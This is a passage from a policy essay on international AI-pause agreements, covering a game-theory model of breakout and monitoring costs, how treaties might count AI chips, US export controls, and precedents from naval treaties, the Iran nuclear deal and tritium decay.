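The head start also depends on how the agreement is enforced. Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that relies on verification would probably be more stable than one in which the chips themselves block forbidden work, because a country that catches a violator can start racing immediately. If the chips block the work, a country that had secretly found a way around the blocks could race while its rivals' chips were still locked. They add that a country with its own chip production could leave this kind of agreement gradually by making chips without the blocking devices, though the others would have time to react.

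### Gan's clock

Gan treats the head start as a result of how research works, and adds the cost of monitoring. A follower six months behind progresses through its own research and by picking up the leader's methods. The leader's methods supply 81 percent of its progress at first, but less as the gap closes, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped.

In the model, computing power doubles every six months while both countries comply. Research speed grows with the square root of computing power, so it doubles every year. As a result, the catch-up time falls to 8.6 months after one year of the pause and 5.7 months after two. The leader's response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program. The main example sets the restart time to zero.

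Gan then assigns values to the outcomes. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out while its rival stays paused, it gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a violator within the response window, the other country restarts and both get 1.0.

A violation stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection within the window reaches 32 percent, because a 68 percent chance of 3.2 and a 32 percent chance of 1.0 are together worth about 2.5, the same as complying. Gan measures monitoring by how many findings a month it would produce, on average, if there were a violation. The least that deters one is

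minimum monitoring = ln[(3.2 − 1.0) ÷ (2.5 − 1.0)] ÷ response window = 0.383 ÷ response window.

With a 12-month window this comes to 0.032 findings a month, or one about every 31 months. Halving the window doubles the monitoring required.

The countries will also accept only a limited amount of monitoring. Each gains 1.5 from cooperating instead of racing, and a unit of monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27, so neither will accept more than 1.5 ÷ 27, or 0.056 findings a month. The minimum needed to deter a violation reaches that limit when the window is 6.9 months long, which happens for the follower 18.9 months into the pause. Inspectors could still deter a violation after that, but the monitoring would take more from each country than it gains from the agreement.

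If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation is supportable through month 31.8 of the planned 36-month pause. After that, a violator could not catch up before the pause ended, so the game no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, the countries never reach an agreement. The last supportable date also moves from month 18.9 to month 14.8 if the leader needs one month to restart, and to month 10.9 if it needs two.

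Rivals with similar resources have less time. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up, but an agreement requires at least 6.9 months, so the two countries can't start one unless monitoring becomes cheaper. Halving the cost of monitoring would lower the requirement to about 3.5 months, which would let them start an agreement.

Powell describes an older version of the same problem, in which a government prefers war because deterring its rival indefinitely would cost more than trying to remove the threat. President Eisenhower worried in 1953 that the expense of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely would push the United States into war or some form of dictatorship. Monitoring an AI agreement would presumably cost far less than a nuclear arsenal, but the parties would also have to keep paying for it.

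Gan's minimum level of monitoring is meant to deter breakouts, but 68 percent would still succeed if attempted. Reducing that share to 10 percent would take about 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times the rate either country would accept. A government that considered a rival's success intolerable would probably reject Gan's minimum and might never find the agreement worth signing.

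### What Gan assumes

The date of 18.9 months follows from Gan's assumptions and is not a forecast. Gan chose the four payoffs, the cost of monitoring, the growth in computing power, and the fixed 12 months the follower has to respond if the leader breaks out. Gan took the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, then fitted the rate at which the follower picks up the leader's methods to those two figures. The direction of the result is more reliable than the date, because the follower's catch-up time has to fall as long as computing power keeps growing and both countries' capabilities don't change.

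A more serious caveat is that the game treats the follower as having won once it passes the paused leader. But in the same model, if the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader waits out the whole 36 months, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human experts in every field, in month 39.6. This happens because the follower's own research is slow, and once it is ahead it has nobody left to learn from.

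As Gan points out, the argument therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower can use it for military or political advantage. If only the final result mattered, a breakout by the follower would not be decisive. Much of the case for worrying about a shrinking window depends on how valuable a lead of a few months would be, which nobody knows.

The threat to restart also has to be believable. The payoffs above assume a 40 percent chance of catastrophe if both countries race, but Gan's simulation of the full scenario gives 80 percent. At that level, the leader would rather stay paused and fall behind than join a race, so its threat would not deter the other country. About six months of safety research would lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat believable. Cooperation can then be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

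### The clock under a cap on chips

A cap on chip stocks would prevent most of the growth in computing power that drives the clock in Gan's model. The results below are inferences from applying Gan's equations to chip fleets that are frozen, shrinking or unevenly replaced, and they do not appear in the paper.

If both fleets stay at their original size, the follower needs about 15 months to catch up, whether it starts on the first day or five years later. That is longer than Gan's 12 months because the follower's computing power doesn't grow during the breakout either.

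If 3 percent of the follower's chips fail each year, its catch-up time rises only from 15.1 months to 15.7 after five years. Research speed depends on the square root of computing power, so losing 14 percent of the chips slows research by about 7 percent. The follower also gets most of its early progress from the leader's methods. This is another reason to doubt that slow attrition would drive a country to break out early, since waiting five years would add only about two weeks to its catch-up time.

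If only the leader replaces its chips, the follower's catch-up time stays the same, because it depends on the follower's own chips and on how far ahead the paused leader is. But the follower has less time to respond if the leader breaks out. Suppose the follower has 12 months to respond when the agreement is signed. If the computing power of the leader's fleet triples in five years, the leader's research becomes about 1.7 times as fast and the follower's response time falls to 6.9 months. At Gan's baseline prices, monitoring stops being worth its cost when the response time reaches 6.9 months. If research speed rose in direct proportion to computing power, as training speed roughly does, the response time would fall to that level during the fourth year.

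| What happens to the chips | Whose breakout | Months to respond at signature | After one year | After two years | After five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power doubles every six months | Follower's | 12.0 | 8.6 | 5.7 | Pause has ended |
| Both fleets stay the same size | Follower's | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 |
| Both fleets lose 3 percent a year | Follower's | 15.1 | 15.2 | 15.3 | 15.7 |
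| Only the leader replaces its chips, one for one | Leader's | 12.0 | 11.5 | 10.6 | 6.9 |

If the follower alone could replace its chips, and its fleet tripled in the same way, its catch-up time would fall from 15.1 months to about 11.3 over five years. The leader would have less time to respond, but still well over the 6.9 months it needs.

All of these figures assume that research into better methods continues only in secret. If lawful research kept cutting the computation needed for a given result threefold each year, a fixed stock of chips would become more capable almost as fast as computing power grows in Gan's model, which is fourfold a year. Breakout times would then start shifting again even without new chips.

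### Compensation and shorter agreements

A commitment problem is easier to solve if the parties can share out the sources of power. Fearon points to the European practice of compensation, under which a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too. This gave the rivals less reason to attack it. A rising state can even benefit from limiting its own strength. A could accept a limit on how fast it replaces its chips, or guarantee B a supply of new ones.

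A might break a guarantee to supply B with chips once A is stronger, and the H200 trade shows how quickly exports can stop. B could rely more on chips that A had already delivered than on promised ones. A limit on A's upgrades is easier for B to trust if inspectors can check it, because B would learn of a violation before A had replaced much of its fleet.

A also needs a reason to accept such terms. Aarne and Petrie note that a leading country may be unwilling to join an equal agreement and the other side could offer concessions to persuade it. They also expect countries that are falling behind to press for guarantees early, while they still have economic and military leverage. A country that expects its chips to age badly is therefore more likely to hold out for better terms before signing than to sign and break out a few months later. The danger is that the two sides misjudge each other's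 limits and reach no agreement.

A short agreement with a scheduled review would limit how far the balance can move before the parties renegotiate, so each shift would be small enough for A to compensate. It would also limit what a violator can gain. In Gan's model, a follower that needs 12 months to catch up can't do so during an 11-month agreement, because the leader restarts on schedule before the follower has passed it.

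As each review approaches, however, both sides have reason to prepare for a race in case the talks fail. If A kept upgrading, B would also be weaker at each review than at the one before, and would face the succession of worse bargains that Fearon describes. The rules that apply if the parties can't agree are therefore as important as the date of the review. If all limits lapse, A gains most from a failure and has little reason to compromise. But if A's permission to install faster chips lapses while the other limits stay in force, A needs a new agreement at least as much as B does.

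## Counting chips by number, age or performance

Whether an agreement restrains Country A's upgrades depends on what inspectors count. If they count only chips, A can replace its chips with much faster ones without changing its total. Inspectors could instead give old chips less weight, add up the speed of all the chips, or use a score that combines speed with memory and the links between chips.

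### One fleet, four totals

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a country has 300,000 chips, 100,000 each from 2020, 2022 and 2024, which resemble NVIDIA's A100, H100 and B200 respectively. Each 2020 chip has 0.3 times the H100's speed, 0.6 times its memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its own memory) and 0.7 times its link speed. Each 2024 chip has 2.3 times the H100's speed, 2.4 times its memory bandwidth and twice its link speed.

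Suppose negotiators base the age discount on the six-year life that the big cloud companies use in their accounts. A new chip counts as one and loses a sixth of that each year, reaching zero after six years. Suppose also that the composite gives speed half the weight, and memory bandwidth and link speed a quarter each. The last column of the table shows each total after the country replaces its 2020 chips with 100,000 new 2024-model chips.

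| What inspectors count | 2020 chips | 2022 chips | 2024 chips | Whole fleet | After replacing the 2020 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| Number, discounted by age | 0 | 33,000 | 67,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |
| Total speed, in H100-equivalents | 30,000 | 100,000 | 230,000 | 360,000 | 560,000 |
| Composite score | 48,000 | 100,000 | 225,000 | 373,000 | 550,000 |

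If the forbidden system again takes 10²⁸ operations and the chips run at 40 percent of peak speed, the original fleet needs 27 months to train it and the upgraded fleet needs 17. The upgrade raises total speed by 56 percent, and training speeds up by the same amount. The composite rises by 48 percent, the age-discounted count doubles, and the plain count doesn't change.

### A plain count

A plain count is the least work for inspectors, who have to confirm that the declared chips exist and are genuine, and look for undeclared ones. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require each party to list the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of the chips in its larger clusters, and to update the list every 90 days.

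If the cap limits the number of chips, a 2020 chip counts the same as a 2024 chip that is nearly eight times as fast. A country with a supplier therefore has a reason to scrap working hardware and install the fastest chips it can get. In the earlier example, replacing chips one for one in this way more than tripled the gap between A and B.

It is also unclear what counts as one chip. The B200 and Huawei's 910C each contain two dies. A manufacturer could put four in one package, and inspectors would still count one chip.

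A simple count of chips works much better if the agreement bans adding any. The mix of models then changes only when chips fail, so the number still working is a fair guide to the remaining computing power.

### A count discounted by age

Under an age discount, the 2020 chips in the example count as zero but still have the combined speed of 30,000 H100s. At 40 percent of that speed, they could repeat the training of DeepSeek-R1 in about four days. Some governments would probably still welcome the discount. A country with an old fleet could argue that its chips would sell for almost nothing, so owning them shouldn't stop it from buying new ones.

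The discount also frees room under the cap every year. Suppose the cap is set at the fleet's discounted total at signature, which is 100,000. A year later the same chips count as 67,000, so the country may add 33,000 new ones. If it fills the available room each year and no chips fail, it has about 457,000 chips after five years, though its discounted count has never exceeded 100,000. Even if the new chips are no faster than the 2024 model, the fleet's total speed doubles over those five years, from 360,000 to about 721,000 H100-equivalents.

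An age-discounted cap therefore limits purchases more than it limits holdings. In this example, the country could eventually buy about 29,000 chips a year, which would sustain a fleet of nearly 2.9 million at 1 percent annual attrition.

Inspectors would have to establish when each chip was made, and its owner would benefit from making it look older. The relevant date is not always obvious, because dies that TSMC made for Huawei in 2023 and 2024 may have gone into chips finished a year or two later. Another problem is that the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong warehouses would lose a sixth of their count every year even if nobody used them.

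A discount equal to the expected failure rate, perhaps 1 percent a year, would do little harm. It might even be useful if inspectors could count chips but not test them. If inspectors can test the chips, they can subtract the failed ones instead.

### Total speed and TPP

US export controls rate chips by Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length.

MacTOPS is a chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. Each step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. Bit length is the number of bits in each number that the chip multiplies. An H100 does 494.5 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP.

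Scher and colleagues define an H100-equivalent as 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,824. Their inspection threshold of 16 H100-equivalents applies to any cluster. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, work together, or are in servers that exchange more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection.

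They prefer speed to other measures because they think it matters most in training, ahead of memory. Speed also fits their limits on training runs, which are set in operations. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ operations, even using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. And since no clear line separates AI chips from other advanced processors, a speed limit lets inspectors cover any hardware that could train AI.

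The limit of 16 chips is a compromise. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so very few individuals would own that many. Clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find, but those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues expect even a limit of 16 to be hard to enforce and accept that it might have to drop to eight.

The proposal adds a separate memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s, to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run across many small clusters. The memory limit affects older chips most. About 50 A100s fit under the speed limit, but only 16 of the 80-gigabyte version fit under the memory limit.

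Under a cap on total speed, a country gains no computing power by replacing old chips. The country in the example could exchange its 100,000 chips from 2020 for only about 13,000 of the 2024 model. It might still do so to save electricity and space. Inspectors would have to identify each chip's model as well as count the chips. They would also need the manufacturer's help to be sure that nobody had slowed a chip with software that its owner could later remove.

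### National allocations in the Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly adopted per-country limits in TPP. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025) allowed most countries outside a group of close allies to each install US-controlled chips with a combined TPP of up to 790 million through 2027. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained under stricter controls.

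The allocation equaled about 50,000 H100s, the figure given in the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Governments that aligned their technology policies with Washington's could double it, to 100,000 "of today's advanced GPUs". Because each faster chip used more of the allocation, it covered about 158,000 A100s or 22,000 B200s.

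Under the Bureau's explanation of the rule, a chip stopped counting if it was lost, damaged, relocated or resold, or if it failed. The list doesn't mention age or retirement, so working chips that a country put into storage would apparently still have counted. Resale is an odd inclusion, since a resold chip still works and may not leave the country. Scher and colleagues are much stricter, and would count a broken chip as working until inspectors certified its destruction.

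It is also unclear how the credit would have worked in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to track each country's progress by adding up the TPP it had licensed, and promised in its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* to publish a table of those totals. The totals wouldn't fall when a chip failed, so someone would have had to report each failure, and the chip's owner would have had a strong incentive to report too many.

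A larger gap was that the allocations covered only the most powerful class of chips. A chip was in that class if its TPP was at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with enough performance per square millimeter of silicon. The V100 fell outside the class because its TPP of about 1,900 is spread over a large die. A country could have bought all 27,648 of Summit's V100s, which together match about 3,350 H100s, without using any of its allocation. A cap meant to limit breakout would need a much lower cutoff, or old chips could add up to a large uncounted fleet.

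Companies that passed a security review received a separate allocation for each country where they operated. These allocations rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 to 5,064 million in 2027, or from about 40,000 H100s to 320,000. The Bureau based them on how fast it expected the clusters that train the largest models to grow, and tried to keep the companies about a year behind those clusters. It set no figures beyond 2027 because AI and the political situation were changing too quickly.

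The limits never took full effect. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, lists the rule as defunct, but the copy of the export regulations that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026 still contained some of its limits.

### The H20 and the case for counting memory

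Total processing performance (TPP) understates how well NVIDIA's H20 runs existing AI models. NVIDIA designed the chip for China with a TPP of about 2,370, just below a US control threshold of 2,400 and less than a sixth of the H100's. Yet IFP, a US think tank, reported in 2025 that the H20 ran models 20 percent faster than the H100.

The reason is that the H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. A model produces text a small piece at a time, and for each piece the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. The arithmetic often takes less time than the reading, so a chip that reads faster produces text faster.

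Chinese companies had ordered about 1.3 million H20s when IFP wrote. The order was equivalent to about 195,000 H100s by TPP, but to about 1.56 million, eight times as many, for running models. IFP argued that running models had also become important for building new ones. Developers use existing models to generate training data, and in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt many tasks before it can learn from the results. IFP wanted the US government to add memory bandwidth to its controls. Shortly afterward, NVIDIA disclosed that the government had restricted H20 exports.

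Measuring only total speed would therefore greatly underestimate what a country could do if it planned to break out with a model it already had. The separate memory limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues partly corrects this. The speed limit alone would allow 106 H20s in an unmonitored cluster, but each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so only 13 fit under the memory limit.

### Composite scores

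Negotiators could combine speed, memory and links in one score, but they would have to agree on the weights, and manufacturers would have a reason to design around whatever weights they chose. Suppose the country in the example halves the link speed of its 2024 chips. Each chip's composite score falls from 2.25 to 2.0, so the cap allows 112,500 chips instead of 100,000, with 12.5 percent more total speed. The slower links would hurt training, but if the country can restore them during a breakout, it gains 12,500 chips without giving up link speed.

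Links are also harder to inspect than memory. The links inside a server are part of its hardware, but cables and switches connect one server to another, and an owner can add those after the inspectors leave. An inspector would have to assess both the existing network and how the owner could later change it.

The first US controls on AI chips, in October 2022, had a similar weakness. They covered a chip only if its processing speed and the speed of its links to other chips both exceeded set limits. NVIDIA slowed the H100's links and sold the result in China as the H800 for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it. In October 2023 the government replaced the test with simpler thresholds for TPP and for TPP per square millimeter (*Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, Federal Register, 2023).

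The slower links may not have mattered much. According to IFP, DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models largely on H800s and H20s. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* says that several improvements in method significantly reduced the cost of training and running V3. A composite that heavily penalized slow links would have underestimated what DeepSeek could do with these chips.

Separate limits are harder to evade than a single score. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which opened the way for H200 sales to China, requires a chip to have a TPP under 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 gigabytes per second. A manufacturer can't offset exceeding one limit by staying further below the other. The rule also requires an independent US laboratory to test a sample from every shipment for speed, memory and link speed,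 which shows that inspectors could check all three if a party let them handle the chips.

### What no chip rating captures

A chip's rating depends on the number format used to measure it. NVIDIA's GB300 does roughly 2,500 trillion 16-bit operations per second and 15,000 trillion 4-bit ones. It counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents by its 16-bit speed, but as 3.8 by its TPP, which is highest at 4 bits. The definition by Scher and colleagues allows either measure, so negotiators would have to choose one.

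Neither may be right for long. TPP treats a 4-bit operation as worth a quarter of a 16-bit one. If developers learned to train the forbidden system entirely in 4-bit arithmetic without losing quality, one GB300 would do the work of about 7.6 H100s running in 8-bit. For training runs, Scher and colleagues deal with this by counting the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, but they have no such rule for stocks of chips.

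Better software also makes a chip more productive without changing its total processing performance (TPP) rating. If engineers raised the utilization of a fleet of A100s from 30 to 45 percent, the fleet would do 50 percent more work. Inspectors could detect this only by monitoring the chips as they run, and a party preparing to break out of the agreement could leave its best software unused until it did so.

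### Revising the unit

The US government has been revising its export limits on computer speed for decades. In the 1990s it measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second, or MTOPS. In 1996, companies could sell machines of up to 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia without an individual license. The government announced increases to 12,300 in 1999, 85,000 in January 2001 and 190,000 a year later, a 27-fold rise in six years. If the limit had stayed at 7,000, exporters would soon have needed licenses for ordinary business servers.

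In 2006 the government also changed the unit. The new one measured arithmetic on 64-bit numbers, which scientists use for physical simulations, and the government later raised the threshold from 0.75 to 70. This unit suited controls on weapons modeling but was a poor guide to the performance of AI chips. Those chips mostly compute with much shorter numbers, so the 2022 controls needed a different measure.

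Export officials raised their limits because faster computers had become common, but a cap meant to preserve breakout time would have to fall as methods improved. The companies that pressed for higher export limits would presumably press for higher caps too.

Scher and colleagues would let the director of the agreement's technical body lower the 16-chip threshold immediately if delay would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the executive council approved it. The United States and China would be the council's first members, each with a veto, so either could keep an outdated threshold that suited it.

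A limit on each party's share would need fewer revisions, because a share keeps its meaning as chips improve. The Diffusion Rule barred approved US companies from placing more than half of their computing power abroad, or more than 7 percent in any one country outside the close allies. The January 2026 rule caps the total TPP of each chip model sold to China at half of what US customers have received. In an agreement between A and B, fixing the ratio of their fleets' total speeds would keep their relative breakout time fairly steady, but both breakout times would shrink if both fleets grew.

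### Where age helps, and which measure to use

A chip's age is more useful as evidence about reported failures than as a reason to count the chip for less. If a party reports that 10 percent of its two-year-old chips failed in a year, when well-maintained fleets lose 1 percent or less, inspectors should suspect that some of the missing chips still work. Records of each vintage would also show when much of a fleet was the same model and so might share a defect like the one that disabled Titan's GPUs.

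An agreement could also set a minimum age before a party may replace a chip, as the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did for warships. That would spread replacements over several years, but it would only slow the gain in computing power unless the agreement also limited total speed.

If a country has to train the forbidden system, total speed tracks its breakout time best, with every working chip counted in full whatever its age. The errors in this measure are usually smaller than those of the alternatives. TPP can overstate the A100's value by a factor of two because the chip lacks an 8-bit training format, but a plain count treats two chips as equal even when one is nearly eight times as fast. If the country only has to run a model it already has, total speed can be wrong by a factor of eight, as the H20 shows. A cap meant to cover that route as well would need a second limit, on the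 fleet's total memory bandwidth.

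## How earlier arms agreements dealt with aging equipment

Between the world wars, governments agreed on when a navy could replace an old battleship, and in 2015 they agreed on what Iran could install when a centrifuge broke. In the late 1980s, some American scientists proposed using the decay of tritium, a gas in nuclear warheads, to make both superpowers disarm.

### Battleships

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed a treaty in Washington to end a race to build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). The text, printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), limits each navy's total tonnage, which is the weight of its ships when fully equipped for sea but without fuel.

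All five countries could build replacements in their own shipyards, but the treaty restricted when they could do so and what they could build. A navy could replace a ship 20 years after its completion, and could start building the new one three years before that. With a few exceptions, no country could begin a new capital ship until November 1931, a pause known as the building holiday. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. Once a replacement was finished, its owner had six months to make the old ship unfit for war and 18 months to scrap it.

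| Country | Tonnage kept, including permitted new ships | Limit on replacement tonnage | Ships of 35,000 tons within that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 525,850 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Britain | 558,950 | 525,000 | 15 |
| Japan | 301,320 | 315,000 | 9 |

Britain's case shows how the rules worked together. It had no battleships under construction in 1921, so the other powers let it build two during the holiday, according to the naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018). The two ships could weigh up to 70,000 tons together, and Britain had to scrap four older ships totaling 91,500 tons, which left it with fewer but better ships. The limit on size kept navies from building ever larger ships within their totals, and the age rule kept the richest navy from replacing its whole fleet every few years.

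Because aircraft carriers were so new, the treaty classed all existing ones as experimental and let navies replace them at any age, within a separate limit on total tonnage.

The treaty had no inspectors. Each government told the others when it started and finished a ship, and gave the ship's weight and dimensions. Battleships were hard to hide because they took years to build, but a ship's weight was difficult to judge from outside. Italy and Japan both built cruisers heavier than the 10,000 tons the treaty allowed.

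In 1930 the London Treaty extended the holiday on building capital ships through 1936. According to the text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States gave up three capital ships, Britain five and Japan one, leaving them with 15, 15 and 9. The treaty set different replacement ages for smaller vessels, such as 20 years for newer cruisers and 13 for submarines. Japan could start replacing some destroyers and submarines early, which helped keep its shipyards in work.

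### Rebuilding old ships

Navies that couldn't build new battleships rebuilt their old ones. The Washington Treaty allowed this only to protect them against aircraft and submarines, and each ship could gain up to 3,000 tons. With some exceptions, mainly for France and Italy, the treaty banned changes to a ship's side armor and to the size, number or "general type of mounting" of its main guns.

The parties soon disagreed about what the rule covered. In the 1920s the United States wanted to modify some older battleships so that their guns could point higher and fire farther. Britain objected that this would change the mountings. The US government disagreed and eventually made the changes.

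New engines may have mattered more. The treaty didn't list them among the forbidden changes, although they had little to do with defense against aircraft or submarines. Between 1933 and 1937 Japan rebuilt three ships of the Kongō class and raised their speed from about 26 knots to 30. In the same years Italy rebuilt two battleships, which became about six knots faster and got larger guns. Both navies became much stronger while their official tonnage hardly changed.

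### Why Japan left

Japan's navy had wanted tonnage equal to 70 percent of the American fleet's and got 60 percent. According to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*, Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the Japanese delegation, accepted limits because the United States would have to reduce its fleet in return, which would make it less of a threat in the Pacific.

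The London Treaty gave Japan a better ratio in heavy cruisers, but only for a few years. Japan could have 12, totaling 108,400 tons, and the United States 18, totaling 180,000 tons. The Americans planned to have 15 by 1935 and agreed not to complete the last three before 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. If they completed those three as early as allowed, and each American heavy cruiser weighed 10,000 tons, Japan would have 72 percent of the American tonnage in 1935, 68 in 1936, 64 in 1937 and 60 in 1938.

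Anyone who read the treaty could foresee that decline. The US Navy had also built less than the treaties allowed, and in March 1934 Congress authorized it to build up to the limits. Japan was already close to its limits, so its actual position relative to the US was about to worsen in other types of ship too.

In December 1934 Japan gave the two years' notice required to leave the Washington Treaty, and the limits in both that treaty and the 1930 London Naval Treaty ended after 1936. Japan had demanded naval equality with the United States and Britain, and both had refused. Officers who opposed the treaties had pushed many of the treaties' supporters out of the navy's leadership. Japan also had less goodwill to lose, because it had seized Manchuria in 1931 and announced in 1933 that it would leave the League of Nations. These reasons probably mattered more than Japan's expected decline, though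 the timing fits the commitment problem, in which a country leaves an agreement before its position weakens.

Leaving the naval treaties didn't improve Japan's position for long. Japan completed two new battleships by the end of 1942, each over 60,000 tons, while the United States completed ten between 1941 and 1944. Katō had been right that a treaty could help the country with the weaker shipbuilding industry.

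Japan also restored a warship it had disarmed. The London Treaty let Japan keep the battlecruiser Hiei as a training ship, provided it removed the side armor, some of the guns and many of the boilers. The restoration began in late 1936 and took a little over three years. Japan would have had to build a new ship if the treaty had required it to scrap the Hiei.

### Iran's centrifuges

The 2015 nuclear deal limited the number of centrifuges Iran could use. These machines enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and Iran's first model, the IR-1, was slow and unreliable. Under the text published by the UN Security Council (2016), Iran could enrich uranium with at most 5,060 IR-1s for ten years, all at its Natanz plant. It could keep another 1,044 at a second site, Fordow, but could not use them for uranium.

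The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Longevity of Major Iran Nuclear Agreement Provisions* (2015) describes this as a cut of about two thirds, which implies that roughly 12,000 machines went into storage. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, continuously monitored the stored machines.

When an IR-1 centrifuge at Natanz failed and inspectors had confirmed the failure, Iran could replace it with another IR-1 from storage. JINSA, a US advocacy group, had argued for drawing replacements only from monitored storage to help ensure that output could not rise. Inspectors also kept an inventory of two key centrifuge parts, rotor tubes and bellows, and monitored the equipment that made them.

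Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could make new IR-1 centrifuges only if its reserve fell to 500, and then no faster than its machines were breaking. Because the limit depended on actual failures, the negotiators didn't have to predict a failure rate. The reserve would probably never have fallen that low, though. Even if a tenth of the 6,104 machines had failed each year, Iran would have used only about 6,000 replacements in ten years.

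The cap was easy to convert into a breakout time. Enriching enough natural uranium for a bomb takes roughly 5,000 separative work units, the standard measure of enrichment. The parties agreed to credit each IR-1 with one unit a year, so the permitted machines could do 5,060 units a year, enough for a bomb in about a year. Starting with partly enriched uranium would shorten that time, so the deal also limited Iran's stock of it to 300 kilograms.

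### Faster centrifuges

A later Iranian model, the IR-2m, does roughly four times the work of an IR-1. If Iran had replaced all 5,060 centrifuges with IR-2ms, its breakout time would have fallen from a year to about three months, with no change in their number. The requirement to replace each centrifuge with one of the same model ruled this out.

That protection had an end date. At the end of the eighth year, Iran could start manufacturing two advanced centrifuge models without their rotors, at up to 200 of each per year. It could make complete machines after the tenth year. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a US think tank, warned that a stockpile of advanced machines would give Iran "surge capacity" as soon as the first limits ended. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) expected breakout times to shrink significantly as Iran expanded its program. The parties knew this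 when the deal began, as the parties in 1930 had known about the American cruisers.

In years 11 to 13, inspectors were to measure Iran's capacity by performance instead of counting machines. *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016), published by the EU's diplomatic service, describes the test. Inspectors would choose a group of connected centrifuges at random, let it run steadily for nine hours and collect everything it produced in the next three. Iran and the IAEA would each analyze half of the samples. Iran would choose the normal operating settings, but inspectors would also test the machines with the gas flowing 15 percent faster and 15 percent slower. This would make it harder for Iran to choose settings that hid what the machines could do.

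The test was never needed for its original purpose, because the deal broke down first. The United States withdrew in May 2018, and a year later Iran began to exceed the limits. It installed faster centrifuges and, from 2021, enriched uranium to 60 percent, most of the way to the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. In February 2023 a senior Pentagon official, Colin Kahl, told Congress that Iran could make enough material for one bomb in about 12 days, down from about 12 months in 2018.

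The faster machines explain only part of that drop. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes so little work that, by a rough calculation, even the original 5,060 IR-1s could produce enough for one bomb in about a week. Faster centrifuges helped Iran build up its stock of 60 percent uranium, but once it had that stock, it no longer needed them for a quick breakout.

The deal's procedures could take about three months, which was far too slow for a 12-day breakout but easily fast enough for a one-year breakout. Inspectors might have to wait 24 days to visit a suspicious site. A complaint could then take about 65 days to bring back UN sanctions, or longer if the parties agreed to extend the process.

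In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants.

### Tritium in nuclear warheads

Most modern nuclear warheads contain a few grams of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts the explosion. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so about 5.5 percent of it decays each year and governments have to keep replacing it. Britain's Trident warhead has a yield of about 100 kilotons, but without tritium its first stage would produce only 0.3 kilotons, according to SIPRI (2020), a peace research institute in Stockholm.

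In September 1988 J. Carson Mark, a former head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, and three co-authors proposed in the journal *Science* that the United States and the Soviet Union stop making tritium. The article's title was "The Tritium Factor as a Forcing Function in Nuclear Arms Reduction Talks". Each country could keep moving its remaining tritium into fewer warheads, but the number it could maintain would shrink:

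working warheads = starting number × ½^(years ÷ 12.3).

The tritium in nuclear warheads decays, leaving 57 percent after ten years and 32 percent after 20. *Groups Urge Nuclear Arms Control By Limiting Production of Materials* (Smith, 1989) reported that Mark saw this decay as a "built-in deadline" for negotiated cuts. By one estimate, the United States and the Soviet Union would have to retire up to half of their 25,000 warheads.

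The United States had already had to stop making tritium because safety and environmental problems had shut its only source, three aging reactors at Savannah River in South Carolina. The American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Tritium Factor* describes a workshop on Mark's idea, which led to a book in 1989. Some people thought the shutdown endangered the US nuclear deterrent, while others saw a chance to turn it into an agreement.

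Soviet tritium production was in better shape, though the Americans were unsure by how much. Los Alamos had reported that the Soviet military reactors were old and unsafe and would close soon. But some US intelligence analysts believed that Moscow could make enough tritium in civilian reactors, and some said it had begun building a new military plant in the Urals. The United States was therefore the only side that an informal halt was certain to affect.

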